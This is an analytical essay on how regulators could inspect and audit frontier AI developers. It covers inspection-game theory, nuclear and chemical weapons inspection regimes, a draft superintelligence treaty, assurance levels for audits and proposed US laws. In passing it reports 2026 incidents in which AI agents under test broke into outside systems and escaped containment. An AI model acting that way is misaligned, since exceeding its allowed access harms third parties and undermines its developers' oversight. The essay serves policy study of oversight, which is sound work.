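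Harrington was interested in a harder case, in which the law caps fines so low that punishing every violation would not be enough. Cut the fine to $8 million and keep everything else the same. The list is now useless, because even a firm that expects an inspection every year would rather pay $8 million than $10 million. But watched firms still comply, provided they care about future years as much as the present one:

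- A watched firm that complies spends $10 million a year. An ordinary firm that cheats pays $0.8 million on average, so the watched firm is $9.2 million a year worse off.
- In any year there is a 30% chance that the watched firm wins its release and a 10% chance that the ordinary one gets caught. The difference between them therefore lasts two and a half years on average and comes to about $23 million.
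- A 30% chance of escaping a $23 million burden is worth $6.9 million. Complying therefore really costs a watched firm $3.1 million, while cheating costs it an expected fine of $4.8 million and gives it no chance of release.

Economists call this effect leverage. It could matter for AI because some of the new laws cap fines at low amounts. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and a company with billions in revenue could easily save more than that by skipping a precaution. The EU's maximum is much higher, at 3% of worldwide turnover, so a decent chance of inspection might be enough to deter violations there without leverage.

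People respond to the scheme, but less strongly than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had 114 Purdue University students play firms for real money. In one version, complying cost a watched player 200, while the expected fine for cheating was only 150. Because compliance would probably earn release from the watched group, the best strategy was still to comply when watched and cheat otherwise. Watched players complied 63% of the time and ordinary players 11%, compared with the 100% and 0% that the best strategy would have produced.

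The theory has gaps too. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their costs. AI developers differ from one another, and their compliance costs are mostly secret. False alarms are also a problem. One variant of the theory adds a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can ever leave. This greatly reduces violations if inspectors never make mistakes, but if they sometimes condemn an innocent firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the agency is back to inspecting everyone.

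### The first violation

The most serious objection to using Harrington's scheme for AI is that all the ordinary firms in it break the rules. Cason and Gangadharan write that these supposed good guys "can afford to cheat". An environmental agency might accept that, since a year of excess smoke from one factory does limited damage and the factory will behave better after it is caught. But if a single violation could be catastrophic, there may be no later chance to correct the firm's behavior.

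The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. With five companies, a watched group of a quarter would usually mean one company, and the other four would be free to risk breaking the rules. Track records also develop more slowly than the technology. Before July 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public record of agents breaking into outside systems, so an agency that relied on past break-ins would have classed both as ordinary while the breaches were happening.

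One partial remedy is for inspectors to examine past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment that tested this. When getting caught led to audits of a player's next two periods, people could cheat until they were caught and then behave well for two periods. When it led to audits of past periods, they couldn't undo what they had done, and they complied more. An environmental inspector can rarely look back this way, because last year's smoke has dispersed, but a developer's logs may still exist. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching the records of old test runs, and the earliest incident was about three months old. If the law required developers to keep such logs, a company that cheated today would have to worry about every future inspection.

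This improves deterrence but does nothing about accidents or a disaster that happens before the audit. To address those, an agency would need signals that appear before a serious violation, such as near misses, so the choice of signals is very important.

### Special inspections of nuclear sites

Two international regimes give inspectors extra powers when they suspect cheating. In both, officials have hardly ever used them.

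The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of its work is routine. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency made about 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020. Under its standard agreements, it may also ask for a special inspection if it considers that the country and routine visits have not provided adequate information.

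Only two cases are well known. In 1992 Romania's new government invited the IAEA to look into secret nuclear work under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In early 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea. Its own samples had contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made, and foreign intelligence had pointed to hidden waste. North Korea refused and the next month announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

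The Korean case helps explain why there have been so few others. The IAEA's suspicion was well founded, but it couldn't force its way in and could only refer the refusal to the UN Security Council. Demanding a special inspection is close to making a public accusation, so it is likely to provoke a crisis with the countries that have something to hide. In 1997 the agency also adopted a quieter alternative, an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places in countries that have accepted it, usually at 24 hours' notice, to resolve a question or inconsistency. Officials who can get in that way have little reason to demand a special inspection.

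### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a stronger power on paper. Any member country can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused country may shield sensitive equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, and can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site.

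No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Yet there have been grounds for suspicion. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Governments instead asked for improvised special missions in Syria and several other countries. The OPCW's director-general remarked that the convention's drafters had designed challenge inspections for a different security and political environment.

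A government that demands a challenge inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and the accused country may retaliate with a demand of its own. If the country is guilty but inspectors find nothing, the visit will help it look innocent. An improvised mission, which usually has the host's consent, avoids much of this risk.

The OPCW still has to prepare for an inspection that may never happen. It trains inspectors to interview witnesses and to take samples around live chemical agents, but most of them must leave after seven years. In May 2025, 51 member countries had not told it where its inspectors could enter, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas. Any of these gaps could delay a mission that needs to arrive quickly.

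*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists the authority to make challenge inspections among the powers that played "crucial roles" in making such agreements work. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that no challenge inspections have taken place. A power can deter without being used, and perhaps this one led some governments to give up plans for chemical weapons. But it did not deter Syria, and the lack of requests could equally mean that nobody takes the power seriously.

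A national AI regulator would be in an easier position than these organisations, because it wouldn't need a foreign government to make the accusation and could enter by force with a court order. But it would still be tempted to choose the milder option. The European Commission sent letters after the incidents of 2026, and it may find, as the IAEA did, that quieter methods usually get enough information to postpone a confrontation.

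### A treaty against superintelligence

Some writers on AI want to copy these powers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists challenge inspections of data centres, made at short notice and on suspicion, as one option for checking compliance. Belfield (2024) is more cautious. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he would leave trials of data-centre inspections to the fifth and last phase of building an international AI agency, and he doesn't tie them to warnings.

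The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than some well-known models of 2025 had used. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

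Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously. Challenge inspections are for suspected sites, and would work as follows:

1. A member country asks for an inspection, or the treaty's own analysts find credible information about dangerous AI activity.
2. The Executive Council considers the evidence and must approve the inspection by consensus.
3. The host country has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
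4. A team that both the accuser and the accused have approved carries out the inspection, and passes on only what bears on the treaty.

No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit. That would be a high limit, given that the chemical weapons regime has had no such inspections in almost three decades.

The 24-hour deadline is much tighter than the one for chemical weapons. It suits a search mainly for chips, because a guilty country would struggle to move thousands of them in a day under surveillance. But the country could easily delete a training log, so the inspectors might find the hardware without learning what it had been used for.

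The consensus requirement looks like a more basic flaw. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and nothing in the article on inspections excludes the accused country from the vote. Either power could therefore veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless its opponents find the votes to stop it.

Scher and colleagues offer a partial answer, since their draft would also have the two powers run independent verification through their own intelligence services. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that another was building superintelligence could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes. The threat of force might persuade a suspect to accept an inspection. It would also make a veto very dangerous, because a country that couldn't get an inspection might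 move towards an attack on weaker evidence than an inspector would have found.

### Looking for forbidden research

The draft would restrict research as well as training, because a limit on training would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to build better models with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 ways of checking whether countries are obeying such restrictions, with the most promising first in each category. In the category for secret projects, whistleblowers come first, followed by two kinds of intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers and officials. International search warrants and inspections come fifth of eight. The rankings are informal, but this order makes sense because inspectors first need somebody to tell them where to look.

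Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants. If countries agreed to this, it would avoid the veto in the earlier draft. Inspectors could then search buildings, files and computers. Research is hard to do without notes and records of experiments, so a secret project would probably leave evidence.

The difficulty is finding the site to inspect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would require monitoring starting at 16 H100s, and Scher considers such small groups of chips effectively undetectable. Larger experiments would be easier to spot, and researchers often need them to find out whether an idea works at full scale.

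For organisations that inspectors already know about, which would include OpenAI and Anthropic, Scher relies more on permanent methods, such as full-time auditors and automated reviews of all research code. So even in this plan, warnings mainly help find hidden projects, and known developers would have inspectors on site whether or not anything had gone wrong.

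## The case for random inspections

An agency that inspects only after warnings will never visit a faulty test programme that produces no warnings, such as Anthropic's hacking tests before July 2026. If it picks at least some of its targets at random, every programme has some chance of a visit, even one that looks healthy.

A lottery also gives the agency a fair estimate of how common violations are, which it can't get by visiting only places that already looked suspicious. But the estimate is rough when there are few visits. If inspectors visit six out of 100 test programmes at random and find nothing wrong, more than a third of all the programmes could still plausibly be faulty.

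A second argument is that a developer who knows what triggers an inspection can avoid the trigger without reducing the danger. If the trigger is an internal alert of a certain severity, the company can make its alarms less sensitive or grade an incident one level lower. If the trigger is a complaint from a victim, the company can focus on keeping victims from noticing. A company that watches its agents closely will also see more problems than a careless one, and so attract more inspections. Random selection avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what the company noticed or recorded.

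Nobody can accuse a lottery of bias, either. After the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, outsiders could only guess at the evidence behind it. With a public draw among all developers, everyone would know why a company was chosen, though not how thorough the inspection was. Random visits may also protect informants, because a company can't be sure that a tip prompted an inspection.

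### How often inspectors must come

The inspection game, which mathematicians developed in the 1960s for arms control, gives a way to calculate how many visits deterrence requires. Suppose that a violation gains a developer 10 if inspectors miss it and costs it 40 if they catch it. The units could be millions of dollars, and the 40 is the company's overall loss, after it has given up the gain. If *p* is the probability of an inspection in a given period and *d* is the detection rate, a violator can expect

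(1 − *p* × *d*) × 10 − *p* × *d* × 40 = 10 − 50 × *p* × *d*.

Violating stops paying when *p* × *d* reaches 0.2. The number of visits this takes depends on how good the inspectors are:

| Detection rate | Probability of inspection needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.1 | Impossible |

With a detection rate of 0.2, the inspectors have to come every time, so the inspections are no longer random. Below that rate, no number of visits is enough, and the agency needs either better inspectors or a larger penalty. The case for random inspections of AI developers therefore depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows yet.

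*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same reasoning for audits of companies that hold personal data. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those 8. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching any given faulty control in one audit and a 69% chance over three yearly audits. The book concludes that the detection rate matters more than the audit cycle.

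Its own numbers support this only weakly. Perfect detection would raise the 32% only to 40%, while checking all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. The cost argument is stronger, because automated checks can improve detection cheaply, while extra auditors are expensive. The 69% is also optimistic because it treats each audit as independent. If an auditor's methods can't reveal a certain kind of fault this year, they probably won't reveal it in two years either.

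### Why neither side can be predictable

If an agency always inspects, the developer complies and the agency pays for visits that find nothing. If the agency then stops inspecting, the developer starts to violate the rules, which gives the agency a reason to start again. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) explain in *Inspection and crime prevention* that if both sides were predictable, one would always want to change its behaviour. The only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is for both to choose their actions at random, with specific probabilities.

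*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) shows that how often the agency inspects and the developer violates depends on what the other side has at stake. With a detection rate of 0.8, the agency inspects 25% of the time, because that makes the developer indifferent between complying and violating. The developer violates just often enough for inspections to break even. If an inspection costs the agency 2 and it values catching a violation at 25, the developer violates 10% of the time (10% × 0.8 × 25 = 2).

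If the law raises the developer's loss from 40 to 90, the agency needs to inspect only 12.5% of the time, but the developer still violates 10% of the time because the agency's payoffs haven't changed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the game to one AI model checking another's work, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It adds that in laboratory experiments, higher penalties do lead to fewer inspections, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. The paradox disappears if the agency keeps the fines, as it does in the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, because bigger fines then make inspections more rewarding.

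The paradox assumes that an agency will inspect less whenever it expects to find little. A regulator with a fixed budget might not reduce inspections from month to month, but its government might reduce them by cutting that budget after several quiet years.

### Announcing the odds

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing the odds of an inspection in advance and sticking to them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends this result, under the name "inspector leadership". The agency announces the odds but not the dates, and decides each time whether to inspect by using something like a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify.

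In the example, the agency would announce an inspection probability of 25%, or slightly more so that the developer strictly prefers to comply. At 26%, a violation leaves the developer 0.4 worse off on average, so it always complies. The agency makes almost the same number of visits as before, but violations fall from 10% to zero. Before the announcement, some violations were inevitable, because the agency would have stopped visiting a developer that always complied. Once committed, the agency keeps visiting at the announced rate however well the developer behaves.

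A promise to inspect at random is hard to keep because the agency must go on inspecting companies it fully expects to be innocent, and someone in the finance ministry will eventually ask why. A law fixing the inspection rate would help. Using the visits to learn how common violations are would also help, because it would give the agency its own reason to continue.

Publishing the odds of inspection may not always be best. Calford and DeAngelo (2020) argue in *Ambiguity & Enforcement* that, in theory, an agency that wants less crime should conceal how it deploys its resources if offenders dislike uncertainty and reveal it if they like uncertainty. Large companies probably dislike uncertainty, which favors keeping the odds vague. But an agency can't publicly commit to secret odds, and if its budget is unreliable, that commitment is probably worth more than secrecy.

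### Companies that count the visits

The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and an opponent who can count the visits. Von Stengel gives formulas for the best strategy. Suppose an agency has one visit to use in four quarters, and a developer is planning a single violation with the same payoffs as before. The inspectors always catch a violation in the quarter when they visit, but can't detect violations from earlier quarters.

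The agency's best plan is to come with a probability of 1/8 in each of the first three quarters and 5/8 in the last. The developer then has two equally good options:

- **Violate at once.** The developer gains 10 with a probability of 7/8 and loses 40 with a probability of 1/8, which averages 3.75.
- **Wait for the visit.** If the inspectors come in one of the first three quarters, the developer can violate safely afterwards and gain 10. That happens with a probability of 3/8, which also averages 3.75.

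If the agency announces the odds of an inspection, the developer will comply until the inspectors have visited, but can then break the rules freely for the rest of the year. To keep that period short, the agency puts most of the probability of an inspection in the last quarter.

A promise of exactly one surprise visit a year is weaker than it sounds, because after the visit the developer knows there won't be another that year. The obvious remedy is to decide at random each quarter whether to inspect, so that a visit in January doesn't make one in April less likely. Von Stengel suggests something similar for treaties, with the parties agreeing on an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number.

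The drawback of random inspections is an uneven workload, especially with so few companies. If each of five developers had a 25% chance of being inspected each quarter, an agency would make no visits in about 24% of quarters and three or more in about 10%. The workload evens out for an inspectorate with thousands of factories, but one for frontier AI would need reserve staff, who are scarce.

Dresher's model also assumes that a violation leaves no trace. If developers had to keep their logs, a violation committed after one inspection would go undetected only until the next.

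von Stengel also mentions a variant in which the game counts "suspicious events" instead of periods of time. An AI regulator with more warnings than inspectors could use this idea and draw lots among the warnings.

### Too few inspectors to go round

When an agency has too few inspectors, focusing visits on a short list of developers can work better than spreading them across all developers. Suppose there are eight developers and the detection rate is 0.8. One random visit a quarter deters none of them if the agency draws from all eight, but it deters four if the agency announces that it will draw only from those four.

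*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) develops this idea with the example of police and speeding drivers. When monitoring is very expensive, it is better to announce where the police will be and get compliance there than to hide them and get none anywhere. Hiding them works better when monitoring is cheaper. By the same reasoning, Lazear recommends telling pupils who find learning hard exactly what will be in the test.

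For AI, the drawback is that some developers go uninspected. An agency could choose a new set of four developers by lot from time to time, so that none was permanently free of inspections. Police forces do something similar, and Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, find that bursts of intense enforcement at random times can be part of the best strategy. Such gaps may be acceptable in enforcing speed limits, but a plan that gives half the industry no reason to comply is hard to defend when the technology might cause a catastrophe.

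Whether to split a team of inspectors between two companies depends on how much half the team can detect compared with the full team. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Rudolf Avenhaus and Marc Kilgour for one inspector and two companies. Suppose half a team detects 20% of violations and a full team detects 80%. Splitting the team gives *p* × *d* = 0.2 at each company, which is just enough. Tossing a coin and sending everyone to one company gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, twice what is needed. But if half a team detects 60%, splitting it is better.

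Outsiders need time to understand an AI developer's systems before they can find much. METR and Redwood Research struggled to get through the material in their six days at OpenAI. A small agency would therefore probably do better with one thorough visit to a randomly chosen developer than with brief visits to all of them.

Choosing which company to inspect by coin toss does not always deter violations. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) models an agency that can inspect one of two companies in each period and always catches a violation when it inspects. If the penalty is larger than the gain from violating, a coin toss deters both companies. If the penalty is smaller, no scheme can deter both forever. The best scheme then uses the companies' records and rewards good behaviour with an occasional period free of inspections, in which the company can safely break the rules.

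This works well in the paper's example, where the penalty is 70% of the gain. The total number of violations, with later ones counting for less, is 0.36, compared with about 7.5 under the older three-group scheme from the previous section. But no government could reward an AI developer by letting it commit a safety violation, so for AI the result is an argument for raising penalties until the coin toss works.

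### What changes with a handful of developers

Some inspection models are accurate only when many companies are being inspected. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, treat the companies as a continuous mass in which no single company affects the outcome. With *N* companies, the error from this approximation is of the order of 1/*N*, which is negligible for 10,000 taxpayers but could easily change the result for five AI developers.

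The developers also watch each other. When an agency has few inspectors, a visit to one company means less attention for the rest. Solan and Zhao (2023) study this link in *When (not) to publicize inspection results*, using a model where each company sees only its own inspections. In an industry of five well-known companies, though, news of an inspection at one would probably spread within days. If the agency had only one team, the other four would know that they were safe until it left. Drawing each company's inspections independently at random would solve this, but only if the agency had enough staff to visit two companies at once.

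One advantage of having few developers is that an agency can cover them all. Deterring five developers at a detection rate of 0.8 takes an average of 1.25 visits a quarter, or five a year. A restaurant regulator could not come close to inspecting every restaurant that thoroughly. But an agency that can make five visits a year could also visit each developer once, so the question becomes whether the dates should be random.

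### Random dates or fixed ones

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) compares the two approaches in a model of a company whose quality changes over time. The company's effort makes high quality more likely. There are no fines, but the company earns more when it has a good reputation. Each inspection reveals the true quality, and the agency publishes the result.

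When inspection dates are fixed, the company has the least reason to make an effort just after a visit, because the next one is a long way off. The agency has to schedule visits close enough together to keep the company working even then, which makes the pressure stronger than necessary the rest of the time. Random visits at a constant rate keep the pressure the same throughout.

Random inspections can require far fewer visits than fixed ones. In one of the paper's numerical examples, effort costs a fifth of the income from a perfect reputation and, if the unit of time is a year, the company discounts the future at 10% a year. The formulas then require fixed visits at least every 1.4 years, but random ones only every 3.2 years on average.

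Random dates are worse for learning than fixed ones, because inspectors will sometimes return after only a week and find out almost nothing new. If the agency mainly wants to discover hazards, and companies need little persuasion to be careful, fixed dates are better. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are checked after a set number of flying hours. When both aims matter, the best policy can be a mixture, in which the agency leaves a company alone for a set time after each visit and then inspects it at a random date.

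Varas and colleagues also find that expensive inspections favour random dates. This seems to contradict Lazear, but the enforcers in the two models have different goals. Lazear's police can't deter everyone, so they have to decide where to give up on deterrence. The agency in Varas and colleagues' model insists on full effort from every company and looks for the cheapest way to get it. A regulator of frontier AI would presumably share that agency's goal, if it had the money.

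Several of Varas and colleagues' assumptions fit AI developers poorly. Inspections couldn't fully reveal how safe a developer is, and governments don't always publish the results. Developers can also face fines. Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to move the best policy towards inspections on fixed dates, because companies that face fines need less additional pressure.

The promise to inspect at random is also harder to check in a small industry. Varas and colleagues point out that an agency with many companies can commit to visiting a certain fraction of them. If an agency visited each of five developers once every 3.2 years on average, about one year in five would pass without any visits. The public couldn't tell whether the agency was still choosing dates at random or had stopped inspecting. The agency could deposit a sealed list of inspection dates with a court each January and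 open it at the end of the year.

The best timing for inspections also depends on the kind of work. A company that neglects maintenance may have a breakdown before a distant inspection takes place, so that inspection does little to motivate it. Random dates work better here because the next inspection could come at any time. In research towards a discovery, idling delays the result and prolongs the project, so an inspection on a fixed date still motivates the company and costs less than random inspections. Frontier developers do both kinds of work, but keeping a model contained during tests is maintenance, which favours random inspections.

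This advantage of random dates can disappear if inspections are imperfect. When evidence of careless work builds up slowly, two visits close together will usually give the same result, so it is better to space them out. But if a company can quickly fix problems before inspectors arrive, random dates are better again. An AI developer could tighten its agents' permissions in an afternoon. Faking a year of test logs would be much harder, so fixed dates are less of a weakness for inspections that rely on records.

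Self-reporting can also favour fixed dates. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a company that volunteers information about its own violations. The agency achieves the greatest possible compliance by inspecting regularly and suspending inspections while a reported violation lasts. The new US state laws also rely on companies' own reports, but a developer can report only what it has noticed.

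Surprise inspections also create practical problems for an AI developer. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may need time to vet the visitors, prepare secure devices for them and arrange supervision, and that it may have to pause or change a large training run. An agency could do some of the preparation in advance by keeping a standing team of vetted inspectors with their own equipment. It could also give a few days' notice of a random visit when it mainly wanted to read old logs, provided the law barred the company from deleting them.

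## The case for scheduled audits, and the case against compulsory inspection

An inspector who arrives unannounced at an AI developer has to learn how the company works before finding out what went wrong. Many people who want outside scrutiny of AI therefore prefer regular audits by returning auditors who know where to look. Others doubt that governments should compel developers to let anyone in, because they think milder measures are enough or that inspections would cause harm.

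### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for regular audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want private auditors to check developers' claims about safety and security, using confidential information. They sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how far outsiders can trust the result:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could miss |
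|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1 (limited)** | A few weeks or months with one system, mostly from the outside | Standard tests found no dangerous ability | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
| **AAL-2 (moderate)** | Months with several systems, internal records and staff | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rules | Faults outside the sample, and secret training runs |
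| **AAL-3 (high)** | Years of continuous access to everything | No large training run went undeclared | A company that has rigged the monitoring |
| **AAL-4 (very high)** | The same access, plus checks of chips and logs and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet |

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. When they wrote in January 2026, auditors had already tried AAL-1, and AAL-2 looked possible by mid-year. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading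 companies. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, less time than even a typical AAL-1 audit takes.

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust. An AAL-1 auditor relies on the company's word. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads its records, but has to assume that the sample resembles the rest. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine everything and automatic monitoring runs for years, but a determined company could tamper with the monitoring.

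AAL-4 deals with this by checking the instruments too. Several teams with no shared dependencies examine the same company. They take sample chips apart to look for tampering and use logs that reveal any later alteration. Employees can earn a reward for exposing hidden computing power. These measures are why only AAL-4 could rule out deception. Even this plan for continuous auditing relies on surprise visits at its highest level.

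The break-ins of 2026 were accidents, so a cheaper audit might have caught them. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 to reveal sloppiness and basic security failures. But the result would have depended largely on which systems the auditor examined. Anthropic's fault was in test environments that an outside firm supplied, and an auditor who spent months on the public version of Claude would have missed it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for examining a company's most visible system and overlooking a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

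The proposal adds triggered reviews and continuous monitoring to scheduled audits, because a finding about an AI system can go out of date within days. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a public model. If the facts behind a certificate changed, the certificate would be invalid until someone checked again.

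### Audits in Illinois and in Congress

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must check whether the developer meets its obligations under the law and assess its internal controls for meeting them. A central obligation is to have a safety framework, but developers write their own, so one with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

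The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would go further for the biggest companies. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, would need a yearly audit against their own frameworks. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

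If the verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government. After a critical safety incident, which includes losing control of a model, a Commerce official could order an extra assessment at any time. If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face would almost certainly have justified one. Such an assessment would be much like a triggered inspection, except that private experts who might already know the company would carry it out.

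A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. This gives the verifier a good reason to report faults early, but also a reason to play down faults it missed. So after an incident, the official would probably do better to send a different verifier.

Supporters like the bill's flexibility. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. But developers and courts would know less in advance about what counts as good enough.

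### Companies that audit themselves

Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board, not to the managers whose work they examine. Banks and listed companies have had them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI developer could do the same. Its auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions. Of the three, auditing the models disrupts releases the most, and its findings go out of date fastest.

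At OpenAI, the staff who handled the July outage hadn't heard about the message board that another team had found. An auditor who traced how warnings passed between teams might have noticed the problem in time.

Internal auditors can also read sensitive material with less risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues don't think such auditors are independent enough to reassure outsiders, but an inspector who arrived after an incident could still begin with the auditors' old reports and ask what the company had done about them.

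### A regulator modelled on FINRA

A proposal that spread quickly in 2026 would have the AI industry regulate itself under government supervision. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026) first suggested an AI version in April, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it in July. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version, which the White House was reviewing.

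In Thomas's design, any US company with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join the body. Its staff would examine everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, and a levy on providers of computing power would cover the costs. A developer could appeal against a ruling to the board, then to a government supervisor and finally to the courts.

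Finding staff might be the hardest part. In SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, the company's founder, Paul Roetzer, guesses that the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers and asks who would audit a lab instead of working in one. Thomas would pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to allow for civil servants.

Thomas doesn't specify what should prompt an examination, but the original FINRA examines firms both on a regular cycle and in response to warning signals. The intervals between regular examinations depend on the risk a firm poses. FINRA can also open a "cause" examination after a customer's complaint or a tip, which concentrates on that particular problem. Between visits, a monitoring team stays in contact with each firm and briefs the examiners before they go in. Through this regular contact, FINRA builds up knowledge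 of each firm that it can use at once when a warning arrives.

FINRA has recently made its examinations more predictable. Reese, its head of examinations, writes in *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency* that firms now learn in advance when their examination will take place, and that some lower-risk firms are examined every six years instead of every four. An AI regulator could hardly copy that interval, since the leading language model six years ago was GPT-3.

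Cause examinations may also work less well for AI, because a stockbroker's customers notice when money goes missing, while an AI developer's customers would rarely know that a model had escaped during an internal test. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and an AI version might start with a handful, as Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out. That would make it easier for the companies to dominate their regulator. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, objects that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

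### Doing without compulsory access

California and New York rely on disclosure and don't require audits. One argument for this approach is that companies know their own systems best. OpenAI and Anthropic also published long accounts of the 2026 break-ins, although no inspector had forced them to.

But disclosure can be slow, as Australia found when OpenAI took 83 days to report the Medicare breach. A legal deadline would help, but only with problems the developer already knows about, since Anthropic could not have reported in April what it discovered in July. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the relevant information is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret, so the public couldn't judge a developer's safety even from a very full report.

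Voluntary testing gives experts access without a legal fight. The UK's AI Security Institute works this way, and developers may be more open with testers who can't punish them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, sees this lack of power as a weakness. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's report, which praised the testers' technical skill but found them dependent on companies' goodwill and disconnected from regulators. The group wants a regulator that can compel access and intervene when testers find a danger. Companies with something to hide, where access matters most, are also the least likely to grant it voluntarily.

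Liability would let each company choose its own precautions and make it pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that this works badly if the harm could exceed the company's assets or if victims are unlikely to sue. Both problems could arise with AI. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer is worth, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Insurance might help with the first problem, but Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related harm from their coverage.

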